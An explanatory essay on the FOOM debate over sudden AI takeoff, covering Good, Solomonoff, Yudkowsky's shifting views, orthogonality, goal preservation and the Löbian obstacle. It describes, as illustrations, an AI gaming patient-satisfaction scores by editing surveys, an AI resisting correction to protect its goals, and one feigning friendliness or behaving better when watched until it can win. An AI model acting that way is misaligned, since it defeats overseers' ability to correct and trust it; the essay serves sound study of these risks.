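# FOOM: the debate over a sudden AI takeoff and whether it could be safe

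## What FOOM means, and the idea before the word (1965–2001)

FOOM is a name for an abrupt AI takeoff. An AI improves its own ability to improve itself, each gain helps it make the next, and within a very short time, perhaps days, it far exceeds human ability. The name comes from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. People in the field care about the speed because they would have almost no time to notice and fix mistakes if the change took a weekend rather than thirty years.

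Three other terms come up often. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far above human ability. A hard or fast takeoff is too quick for people to react to while it happens, and a soft or slow one takes years or decades. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. The philosopher Toby Ord uses this term very broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), including cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Alignment means that an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend or value. A capable system can still be misaligned. For example, a system that a hospital tells to raise its patient-satisfaction scores might do so by quietly editing the surveys.

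The word "FOOM" imitates a sound. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, guesses that it is the noise of a substance instantly expanding to a huge volume. On the wiki page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* at LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, a reader asked in July 2011 what the letters stood for, and an editor explained that they stood for nothing. The word dates from at least September 2007, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a short essay called *Three Major Singularity Schools*. Yudkowsky (2007) wrote that the feedback cycle of machines improving machines "goes FOOM, like a chain of nuclear fissions gone critical". The German magazine Der Spiegel (2026) traces the word only to 2008, the year of the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate. Older mailing lists may hold an earlier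 use.

Whether a nuclear chain reaction grows depends on how many further fissions each fission sets off, on average. The same arithmetic applies to AI improvements. If each improvement leads to 0.9 more, a single one produces ten in all, counting itself, and the chain dies out. If each leads to 1.1 more, the hundredth round after the first improvement brings nearly fourteen thousand. The average doesn't determine how long a round takes, though, and a chain with five-year rounds would not be a FOOM. Yudkowsky expected short rounds because the research would run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

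### Four claims in one word

A prediction of FOOM combines several claims, and definitions differ in which ones they include. LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion* distinguishes hard from soft takeoff by speed alone. *AI Takeoff*, a later entry from the same community, describes a hard takeoff as fast, abrupt and local. It helps to consider speed, continuity, locality and cause separately, since each can be present without the others.

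A takeoff's speed is separate from its continuity. If the research ability of the best AI system doubled every two weeks for six months, the takeoff would be continuous, since no system would be more than twice as good as the one before it. It would also be fast, with the last system about eight thousand times better than the first. If instead one discovery lifted AI overnight from the level of an average engineer to that of the best engineer alive, and little happened for the next decade, the takeoff would be slow but include a jump. Real forecasts also mix the two. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is known for predicting a "slow takeoff", but according to AISafety.info, the growth he has in mind eventually becomes very fast.

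Locality concerns whether one group pulls ahead of the rest or many advance together. If ten companies copied one another's methods within a week, they could all go through a very fast takeoff without any of them ending up ruling the rest. A single firm with a well-kept secret might leave everyone else behind, but take twenty years to do it. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about locality in a live debate in 2011. Hanson (2011) records the motion in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*. It was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first movers of the farming and industrial revolutions did of theirs.

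AI ability could also leap through human work alone, for example if engineers found a training method that got a thousand times more out of the chips already in data centres. Yudkowsky has moved some way towards this picture. According to AISafety.info, he now thinks that ordinary improvement by human researchers may produce big leaps before any self-improvement does. Conversely, an AI that does a tenth of a laboratory's research and speeds up the rest a little already counts as recursive self-improvement in Ord's broad sense, though nobody would call it FOOM.

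A laboratory that measures how much its AI speeds up its research learns something about the cause of FOOM, but very little about whether it could get ahead of its rivals.

### Good's argument

The idea is almost half a century older than the word. I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. His *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), a report written for IBM, describes a machine designing a better machine and an "explosion" that follows from it. Later writers quote the version in his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965):

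1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

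Quotations of the passage often stop just before the proviso about docility.

The inference from the definition to a better machine is almost certainly sound, because a machine that beats people at everything also beats them at designing machines. But this gives only one better machine, and an explosion needs a long series of them. Ord notes that Good's text only implies the repetition. Even repetition is not enough, because each machine must improve on the last by enough to keep the process going, and Good's passage includes no premise that it would.

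The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise in *The Singularity* (2010). He calls it the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers also shows that it could fail if, for example, a 10% gain in one generation brought only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. The machines would then never get more than about 21% above where they started. With a steady 10% gain per generation, they would pass a hundred times the starting level in 49 generations. Everything Good said about design holds in both cases, because each new machine is better than its maker, but only the steady gains produce an explosion.

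Intelligence might also have a ceiling, or cleverer systems might be no better at design. Chalmers thinks the thesis can survive a good deal of this, since it only has to hold for one kind of system, over enough generations to reach superintelligence. That is a fair reply to the objection that growth must stop somewhere, but not to the objection that returns shrink from the first step. Whether they do depends on how research works, and no definition of intelligence can settle it. Chalmers also concedes that for almost any scale of intelligence on which the argument succeeds, there is another, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. The claim therefore has content only once someone specifies which quantity is supposed to explode.

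In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) considered the possibility that a brain, real or artificial, becomes unmanageable above a certain number of neurons, much as a business or a country can be too large. He preferred more mundane explanations for the limits of human brains, such as that a bigger head would make people top-heavy, and he judged it "odds on" that machines had no such ceiling. The essay's closest thing to an argument about the size of the gains is a guess about cost. Good guessed that once engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, a small percentage more money would buy a baby Newton. They could then teach it how it was built and have it design a larger and cheaper machine. He offered no comparable argument about the gains from later steps. He was also wrong about the date. He guessed 1978 in the 1962 essay, and in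 his 1965 paper he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before the end of the century.

### Solomonoff's arithmetic

How fast would the explosion go, if it came? The simplest answer is a sum that Yudkowsky published in 1996 and that Chalmers quotes. Assume that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that machines of human ability take the research over. The first doubling takes two years. The machines now think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one calendar year, the following one six months, and so on:

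2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. After the first ten, the machines run about a thousand times faster than at the start, and the end of the four years is a day and a half away. Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete and stopped endorsing its argument from hardware trends.

Chalmers credits the underlying argument to Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of machine learning, whose own version is more careful. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, starts from the moment when society can afford to buy artificial computer scientists in bulk. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community counting as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let *R* be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. *R* = 1 means that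 a year's spending, at the starting price, buys as much research capacity as the entire human community has. There are two equations:

d*c*/d*t* = *R x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A c*

According to the first, the community grows as fast as money can buy machines. The second makes the percentage growth in computing per dollar proportional to the number of researchers working on it. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.1733, so that humans alone would double computing per dollar every four years, as they were doing in 1985. A community twice as large does it in two. Together the equations give

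d*c*/d*t* = *R* + *A*(*c*² − 1)/2

and the square is what makes the difference. Once *c* is large, doubling the community roughly quadruples its growth, and a quantity that grows like this reaches infinity at a finite date, however small the spending. Solomonoff put that date at 4.62 years for *R* = 1, at 11.11 years for *R* = 0.1 and at 21.51 years for *R* = 0.01. Cutting the budget by a factor of a hundred delays the infinity less than fivefold.

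He also estimated that hardware to match one human brain cost perhaps $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring that down to $100 million. Someone who then spent $10 million a year (*R* = 0.1) would reach the infinity about eleven years later, in the mid-2030s.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He noted that in science such a result usually means the equations have broken down, and he thought the continued exponential fall in the cost of computing was the assumption most likely to fail. He settled on an estimate of at least hundredfold growth in those eleven years. Ord has since shown that an infinity of this kind also requires the time for each round of improvement to shrink towards zero. The model is still a good illustration of how some of the claims inside FOOM can hold without the others. Machines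 doing research drive the whole process, and it ends very fast, but *c* climbs smoothly throughout, and no project gets ahead of any other because the equations contain only one community.

### Vinge and the seed

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the idea to a wider public and called the event the Singularity. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from self-improving AI, from computer networks that "wake up", from people merging with their machines, or from biologists improving the brain. He also saw that speed and intelligence are different things, a distinction missing from the four-year sum. A dog's mind running a thousand times faster might never reach a human insight.

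Vinge wrote that if nobody managed to automate the design work behind better hardware, the performance curves would flatten and the runaway would never start. The early record on that kind of automation was poor. Solomonoff reports that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon could not get their General Problem Solver, a famous program of the 1950s, to improve its own methods. He also reports that Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, though successful in several other fields, had not come up with good rules of thumb for itself.

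Around 2001 Yudkowsky took up this task under the name "seed AI", meaning an AI built to improve itself. Yampolskiy (2015), in a survey of self-improving software, dates the wish for such software to the beginnings of computer science. Good's argument starts with a machine that already surpasses everyone at everything, but a seed could start as an unimpressive program, well below human level, as long as it was good at improving itself. Chalmers accepted that this skill would be enough in principle, though he saw no clear example of such a system below human level.

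When Yudkowsky and Hanson debated this in 2008, they and those who joined in later disagreed about how abrupt, how local and how safe the change would be. Good had already given offhand answers to all three questions. He expected the change to be abrupt, with medicine making "giant strides every month". He hoped it would end up local, in a single machine controlled by the United Nations, and supposed that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would decide to join together. In the 1959 report, he allowed for either a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and said the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Vinge doubted that anyone could do this by building rules into them. He thought that rules strict enough to work would make a weaker machine, and that competition would favour the people who left them out.

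## Would a self-improving AI turn out good by itself? (1996–2015)

Unlike Good, the young Yudkowsky believed that nobody needed to give the machines good aims, because a superintelligence would work out what was right better than any human could, and then do it. On that view, FOOM would be the best thing that could happen and should come as soon as possible.

In November 1996, aged seventeen, Yudkowsky announced his essay *Staring into the Singularity* on a mailing list. The announcement, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996), summed up the essay's practical advice as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Two weeks later, after another list member questioned his certainty, he explained his reasoning.

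In that reply, *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky (1996) began with how goals depend on one another. A person crosses a room to get a tissue, wants the tissue to blow their nose, and blows their nose to stop an itch. Most such chains end in a goal that evolution or upbringing put there without any justification. A mind that questioned all its goals would notice this and look for one that justified itself. Until it found one, its best policy would be to keep looking. Such a goal would hold for every mind, so he argued that a superintelligence would end up ethical, as long as the discovery could override whatever its builders had put in. He therefore thought it dangerous to build in anything like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people.

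In a February 1997 post, *Re: Boredom*, Yudkowsky (1997) concluded that someone would have to engineer the missing goal, and that this required solving both the First Cause and the problem of conscious experience. That year he also found an argument for going ahead without an answer. He reconstructed it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of several essays about his early mistakes that he wrote in September 2008 (collected on the site Read the Sequences). The argument was that if life has no meaning, every outcome has a value of zero, so this possibility doesn't affect which action has the highest expected value. On this view, people can act as if life has a meaning, and since they don't know what it is, they should build a superintelligence to find out. Anyone who objects that it would wipe out humanity must think either that wiping out humanity is right, or that nothing is right,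 in which case building it isn't wrong either.

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) argued that good goals would win as an AI kept rewriting itself. Arbitrary goals would have many chances to disappear, and once gone they wouldn't come back. Goals with reasons behind them would survive, and he held that "questions of morality are questions of truth". He gave an 85% chance that there was a point beyond which the logical goals were certain to win, at least in AIs that humans could design. The document also lists sixteen reasons why superintelligences might leave the human world more or less recognisable. The last, which he rated "very slightly plausible", is that they might keep arbitrary goals, perhaps ones that humans had programmed into them.

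Yudkowsky had become much less sure that any of this would be good for people. He now admitted that he had called the superintelligences ethical without any idea what "ethical" meant, and that the ultimate good might involve breaking humanity down for atoms. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, written that September, Yudkowsky (1998) accepted that his work might lead to a painful death for everyone, but he still wanted to go ahead.

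### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000 and looked minor. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalls thinking that some people might prefer not to be killed by an AI, even if life was meaningless. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was funding Yudkowsky's institute.

This breaks the argument from expected value. Suppose there is a 50% chance that life has a meaning, and that building the superintelligence is then worth 10 and not building it is worth 0. If the other half contributes nothing, building has an expected value of 5 and not building has an expected value of 0. But suppose that in a world without objective meaning the machine kills people who would rather live, and that this counts as −1,000. The expected value of building is then 5 − 500 = −495. The meaningless case can be left out only if nothing that happens in it matters to anyone, and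 being killed would matter to the people in it.

Yudkowsky treated the problem as a minor flaw to fix. His original plan had been to get any superintelligence, by every method at once, as fast as possible. Now he wanted a fallback morality in case superintelligences didn't produce motives from pure logic, so for the first time he had to think about how to put a morality into a program. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he describes the result as a contingency plan for an event he still thought unlikely.

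The contingency plan grew into the nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which used "Friendly AI" for systems that benefit humans and don't harm them, even after improving far beyond human level. Yudkowsky thought an extremely rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome, but he also argued that designers should plan for one as a matter of caution. A cautious forecast of a toll bridge's income might assume half the expected traffic, but a cautious engineer would design the bridge for ten times the expected traffic. In the same way, a designer of Friendly AI should assume a hard takeoff in weeks or hours, drastic changes to the AI's way of thinking, no chance to pull the plug, and no room for unrecoverable errors.

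He also assumed that the programmers would make fundamental philosophical errors. An AI with a fixed list of good deeds would keep those errors, so he divided the work into three problems. Content is getting a particular decision right, acquisition is building an AI that can learn what is right, and structure is building one that wants to learn it. He considered only structure unique to Friendly AI, because a smarter machine would be better at learning ethics anyway, if it wanted to. That condition was a large change from the 1996 position.

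Even then he hadn't quite given up the old belief. He still meant to start programming as soon as the money arrived, and in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he criticises himself for not saying "Stop" after he had noticed the problem. He broke with the belief some time after 2002, and *My Naturalistic Awakening* traces the change to a science fiction story he was writing. In the story, a mindless physical effect forces a certain outcome, along with whatever earlier events lead up to it. He saw that this effect, natural selection and human intelligence all restrict the future to a narrow region of what is possible, and he called anything that does so an optimization process.

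In this view, an AI takes in information, uses a model to predict what each action would lead to, scores the predictions with a utility function (a rule that assigns a value to every outcome), and does whatever scores highest. With a different utility function, the same machinery would pursue different outcomes. No part of it searches for the meaning of life. When he reconsidered his 1997 design in this light, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. This is roughly what one would expect, since the machine would keep equipping itself for a purpose it never found.

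### The argument in steps

The biography shows why one person changed his mind, which is weak evidence about whether he was right to. The belief itself needs four premises:

1. Some moral truths hold for every mind.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind will find them.
3. A mind that finds them will act on them.
4. Acting on them is good for human beings.

Yudkowsky based the first premise on the chain of goals. But even if every chain of justification ends somewhere, they need not all end in the same place, just as everyone has a mother but not the same one. There are better arguments for moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2009, 56% accepted moral realism or leaned towards it, and 28% rejected it or leaned against it.

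The second premise is fairly safe if the first is true. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky recalls thinking that any fool could see the link between intelligence and ethics, since nobody can explain the Prisoner's Dilemma (a standard puzzle about cooperation) to a chimpanzee. The example shows only that ethics requires some intelligence, not that intelligence is enough. Still, a machine that outperformed people at every intellectual task would presumably outperform them at moral philosophy too.

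Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. A good fraudster, for example, understands what the victim will feel and uses that knowledge. Internalism is the view that sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation with it. Philosophers in the same survey split almost evenly on it, with 35% for, 30% against and the rest choosing neither. Even if internalism is true, it isn't enough, because a stronger motive can override a weak one.

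Yudkowsky himself stopped taking the fourth premise for granted in 1998. If the moral truth is that the universe should contain as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might conclude that the atoms in human bodies would produce more pleasure if arranged differently.

### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard reply to the third premise in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to his orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. The "more or less" allows for exceptions, such as a very simple system that couldn't hold a complicated goal.

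The case for it is close to Yudkowsky's picture of an optimizer. If a machine could predict how many people any plan would cure of malaria and how many paperclips it would produce, engineers could have the machine choose the plan with the most cures or the one with the most paperclips, and its predictions would be equally good either way. Yudkowsky similarly argues in his 2008 essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments* that, because a mind is a physical system, for any mind that responds to an argument in one way, someone could in principle build another that responds in the opposite way. He was especially scornful of the idea of a moral principle that nobody needs to program "Because Any AI Must Inevitably Conclude It", having spent years looking for one himself.

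The thesis is about what is possible, though people on both sides sometimes read more into it. It doesn't imply that an AI's goals would be random or probably bad. Bostrom thought people could often predict them, for example from what the AI's designers intended or from the human mind it was copied from. In *The Value Loading Problem*, Yudkowsky (2015) concludes that cognitive power does nothing to prevent bad goals, so somebody has to put good ones in. He adds that worrying about superintelligence doesn't mean expecting it soon.

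A moral realist can answer that Bostrom's definition of intelligence wrongly leaves out the ability to judge goals. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his own pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Monday. He makes no mistake about facts or means and ends, yet he seems irrational. If he is, reason can criticise goals as well as methods, and a superhumanly rational mind would see that it had no reason to fill the galaxy with paperclips. Bostrom considers this objection and replies that a machine could have all the planning ability yet lack whatever else full rationality requires.

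Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon turned this reply into an objection in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022). They think the argument that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would destroy humanity uses "intelligence" in two senses. Orthogonality requires it to mean skill at reaching given goals, but a machine that outstripped humans altogether would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to think about its goals as well as its methods. An AI that could rethink physics but never wonder whether paperclips were worth making would lack an ability that ordinary people have.

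This is the best version of the realist's case, and it shows that the thesis depends on a definition, but it doesn't make the machine any safer. A mind that wonders whether paperclips are worth making needs some standard to judge by, and if its only standard is the number of paperclips, it will conclude that they are. People sometimes reason their way to better values, but they start with sympathy, a dislike of hypocrisy and a wish for other people's approval. An AI also doesn't need every human ability to be dangerous. One that is far better than humans at chemistry, finance and persuasion could do enormous harm, even if philosophers wouldn't call it generally intelligent. To restore the old hope, a realist would have to show that anything that becomes very good at planning must also come to care about moral reasons, and neither Parfit's example nor Müller and Cannon's objection shows that.

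People who aren't worried about AI can still accept that it wouldn't turn out good by itself. In a 2016 reply to Yudkowsky on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of Yudkowsky's claims too full of jargon to judge.

### Would good goals last?

Another hope is that people could give an AI good goals before takeoff and that it would keep them while everything else about it changed. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro gave the main argument for this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Suppose an agent judges every plan by a utility function *U*, and someone proposes replacing *U* with another function, *V*. The agent also uses *U* to judge this proposal. A future self that pursues *V* will usually produce less *U* than an equally capable one that still pursues *U*, so the agent refuses. In Omohundro's example, an arsonist wants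 to change an agent that loves books so that it enjoys burning them.

He noted that an agent might still change its goals if storing them took up too much memory, if the goals referred to themselves, or if the change would make its threats more believable to others. An agent's tendency to keep its goals follows from having goals and thinking ahead, and doesn't depend on a survival instinct or any feeling about its identity.

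The argument holds for any *U*, so an AI would have as much reason to protect a bad goal as a good one. If the hospital system that edits surveys to raise its patient-satisfaction scores could think about its own future, it would expect an engineer's repair to lower the scores and would have a reason to prevent the repair. By the same reasoning, a machine in the Econlib exchange whose only goal is paperclips also has reasons to improve itself, gather resources, and seem friendly to its programmers until it is nearly certain of winning.

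The argument also assumes that the AI has a definite utility function and understands itself well enough to protect it. A half-built AI may meet neither condition. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, from December 2008, Yudkowsky suggests that an AI's values may drift during a FOOM and then "freeze (forever)". If so, the AI would keep whatever goals it had when it became able to defend them, which may not be the ones its programmers wrote.

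Perfect preservation might not even be desirable. In a mailing-list exchange with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, Yudkowsky (2003) argued that an AI needs room for moral growth, "not a morality frozen in time". A machine that had kept the moral opinions of 1800 would be a disaster. So an AI should preserve something like a willingness to accept good corrections, which is what he had meant by structure in 2001. This willingness is harder to specify than a list of good outcomes, and an agent that pursues a fixed utility function has no general reason to have it.

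### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that wants its successor to keep its goals also has to be able to tell whether the successor will keep them. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, which approve others in turn, like a pattern of tiles.

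They had a reason to want proofs rather than good odds. Suppose each new generation has an independent 1% chance of losing the original goal. Over 49 generations, which is how many it took to pass a hundredfold improvement at 10% each, the chance of losing it at least once is about 39%. A proof would remove this risk, as long as its assumptions were true. But the simplest agent that relies on proofs runs into trouble:

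1. The first agent reasons in a formal system *T*, a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof such as those of arithmetic. It takes an action only when it has a proof in *T* that the action will achieve its goal.
2. It considers building a cleverer agent that follows the same rule, with the same *T* and the same goal. It can't work out in advance everything the new agent will do. If it could, there would be little point in building it.
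3. It does know that whenever the new agent acts, there will be a proof in *T* that the action achieves the goal.
4. To conclude that the action really will achieve the goal, it needs a further principle, that whatever *T* proves is true.
5. *T* can't prove that principle about itself unless *T* is inconsistent. So the first agent never gets the proof it needs, and doesn't build the successor.

The fifth step follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement *S*, if *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true", then *T* already proves *S*. If *T* could prove that all its own proofs were sound, it would prove "if *T* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it would then prove 0 = 1.

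The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let *L* be "if *T* proves this sentence, then *S*". Suppose *T* proves *L*. Then *T* can also prove that it has proved *L*, and from these two facts it can prove *S*. *T* can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *T* proves *S*". Combined with the principle of trust, "if *T* proves *S*, then *S*", this gives "if *T* proves *L*, then *S*", which is *L* itself. So *T* has proved *L*, and *S* follows. The argument works for any *S*, even a false one, so the principle of trust has to be dropped.

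The agent has no particular doubt about *T* and acts on proofs in *T* all the time. If the new agent showed it each proof before acting, the original agent could check the proof and agree. But the new agent, which thinks faster, would have to wait for the original at every step, and much of the benefit of building it would be lost.

An obvious workaround is to give the first agent a stronger system, *T* plus the axiom that *T* is sound. It can then approve a successor that uses plain *T*, but that successor can only approve one with a system weaker than its own. An agent that started with 49 such axioms, each stating that the system before it is sound, could approve at most 49 generations of successors.

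Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented ways to avoid running out of layers. One, devised by Benja Fallenstein, replaces the fixed number of layers with a variable, so that an agent can approve a successor with the same design. Fallenstein also constructed an endless series of sound theories, each of which proves the next consistent. These constructions show that the obstacle isn't absolute, but they are rather artificial, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff said they had only partly dealt with the underlying puzzle. They extended the approach to agents that know only part of their surroundings, and very crudely to probabilities, but left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself.

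The logical limits are less strict for a system that reasons with probabilities. In another paper from 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that a system can hold consistent beliefs about its own probabilities if it tolerates an arbitrarily small error. Their proof shows that such beliefs exist but doesn't give a way to compute them. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues gave a procedure that learns to trust its own later beliefs, but it is far too slow for practical use.

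The theorem doesn't directly apply to trained neural networks, because they don't choose their actions by searching for proofs. The closest thing to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) reviewed the self-improving systems that people have built and found that these had replaced such proofs with statistical estimates and tests. One of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrites the code around a language model and uses external benchmarks to judge the result, so the theorem doesn't stop it from approving its successor.

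Tests give a weaker kind of trust. If a successor passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, then at 95% confidence its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million decisions. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble later situations, which is doubtful after a large jump in ability, and that the successor doesn't behave better when watched. The Löbian obstacle is therefore a poor guide to whether today's systems can improve themselves. It is better evidence that guarantees are hard to get, because researchers struggled to show that even an agent with a perfectly explicit goal and flawless logic would keep that goal through a long series of rewrites.

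### What speed changes

If the young Yudkowsky had been right, a sudden takeoff would have been an advantage, because the machine would reach the moral truth sooner. In *Singularity Analysis*, however, he expected AIs to act on provisional goals up to "some unknown point" and on the true ones only after that. Before that point, a machine might become able to take a planet apart without yet knowing whether it should. A fast takeoff would shorten this dangerous period but also leave people less time to intervene.

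If orthogonality is true, a faster takeoff wouldn't tend to make an AI's goals better or worse. It would only give people less time to find and fix a mistake.

By Omohundro's argument, a fast takeoff is useful if the AI's goals are right from the beginning, because thieves, rivals and careless managers would have less time to tamper with them before the AI could protect itself. But engineers would also have less time to fix any errors. A slower takeoff allows more time for both tampering and correction, which is better if the first version of the goals is likely to be wrong, as Yudkowsky assumed in 2001.

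Trust between generations depends on the number of rewrites as well as the time they take. One enormous jump requires only one handover, but the successor may be very hard to understand. Dividing the jump into fifty small steps makes each handover easier to check, but the checking takes time. If people spent a month testing each of 49 generations, the tests alone would take just over four years. AI systems could do some of the testing, but someone would then need a reason to trust the testers. A project with rivals may not have four years. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky advised that any deliberate slowing of an AI's ascent should be short compared with the gaps between projects, so that a less careful team wouldn't get there first.

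## Yudkowsky's argument that self-improvement would be abrupt (2008–2014)

In 2001 Yudkowsky had told designers to plan for a hard takeoff, partly as a precaution. By late 2008 he was arguing that one was likely, in a series of posts (now on LessWrong) from an exchange with Hanson on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. He expected an AI's abilities to rise sharply over weeks or hours, until it could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades.

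Yudkowsky first listed five things that can make progress jump, then argued that one of them, recursion, leaves almost no room for a takeoff slow enough for people to follow. The forecast of FOOM depends on this argument about recursion, because the list alone supports only the claim that an AI's progress might be uneven.

### Five sources of discontinuity

Yudkowsky gave the list in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* and *Recursion, Magic*, both from November 2008. It starts with the cascade, in which one improvement makes another possible, which makes a third possible, and so on. Humans and chimpanzees share 95% of their genetic material, by Yudkowsky's figure, and their lines separated only a few million years ago. He guessed that in the human line, better models of other apes led to better models of oneself, then to language, then to politics, and so to selection for outwitting rivals. In chimpanzees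 the series never started. The human series required natural selection only to come across a run of easy improvements, not to speed up.

He put little weight on the example. In *Hard Takeoff*, from 2 December, he wrote that the gap between the species "lightly suggests" a threshold at which general intelligence becomes far more powerful. He admitted that a few million years is long enough for many separate changes to add up, and that all of this may be irrelevant to machines that programmers build.

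A cycle is a cascade that repeats the same step. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission caused. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December 1942, with layer 57 in place, the team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps. After each early step, the radiation rose and then levelled off. After the last step, *k* was 1.0006 and the radiation kept rising, doubling every two minutes. Fermi let the reactor run for 28 minutes.

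At *k* = 0.9994, the reaction would have died out. So a very small change in the pile made a very large difference to the outcome, although the physics itself did not change abruptly.

Readers argued about the comparison straight away. One thought it favoured Hanson, since Fermi had relied on a well-established theory to make a precise forecast. Another answered that Hanson had no such theory of AI, but agreed that Yudkowsky hadn't produced a model to put numbers on his forecast either.

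The pile is also a poor example of abrupt growth. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) explains that about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, as fission products broke down. Without them, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. A doubling takes about 1,155 rounds of fission in either case, but the late neutrons made the average round 1,200 times longer, which gave Fermi time to watch the instruments and stop the reaction. The need to run slow experiments or build new chip factories might likewise lengthen each round of an AI's self-improvement.

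The third source is insight, a piece of knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. Yudkowsky imagines creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, and later the ability to add 6 to odd numbers. They collect special cases until general addition would no longer help them reproduce. A person who understands addition gets all the cases at once. He expected such a jump when an AI became able to do AI theory, which he described as being able to rewrite the standard textbook. He thought the real FOOM would begin there. One reader noted that if FOOM did not begin until then, people might have years or decades of warning.

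The fourth, recursion, occurs when an AI works on the design of its own thinking. Yudkowsky gives two examples, and both fail. The first is an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. A programmer can run the compiler on itself. Suppose this makes it 20% faster, and it uses the extra speed to find more improvements. The next version would then be 24% faster than the original and the one after that 24.8%, but the total speedup would never exceed 25%.

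The other example is Lenat's program Eurisko, which used rules of thumb to design things such as fleets for a space war game, and had rules for changing those rules. It started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to cases close to the extremes. It won a championship in the game, but its self-improvements led to too few others, and it stalled even though Lenat was helping to prune its rules. The evidence from Eurisko is also weak. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post urging other programmers to rebuild it, said that nobody was known to have reproduced Lenat's results.

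Yudkowsky called the last source "magic", meaning methods that nobody has thought of yet. The Victorians might have predicted giant engines or flying machines, but hardly nanotechnology, which took only human intelligence to develop. A mind smarter than ours looking for a quick way to improve itself would probably find such methods. This is a fair reason to widen one's estimates of what such a mind could do, but it is weak evidence about how quickly the first one would reach that level.

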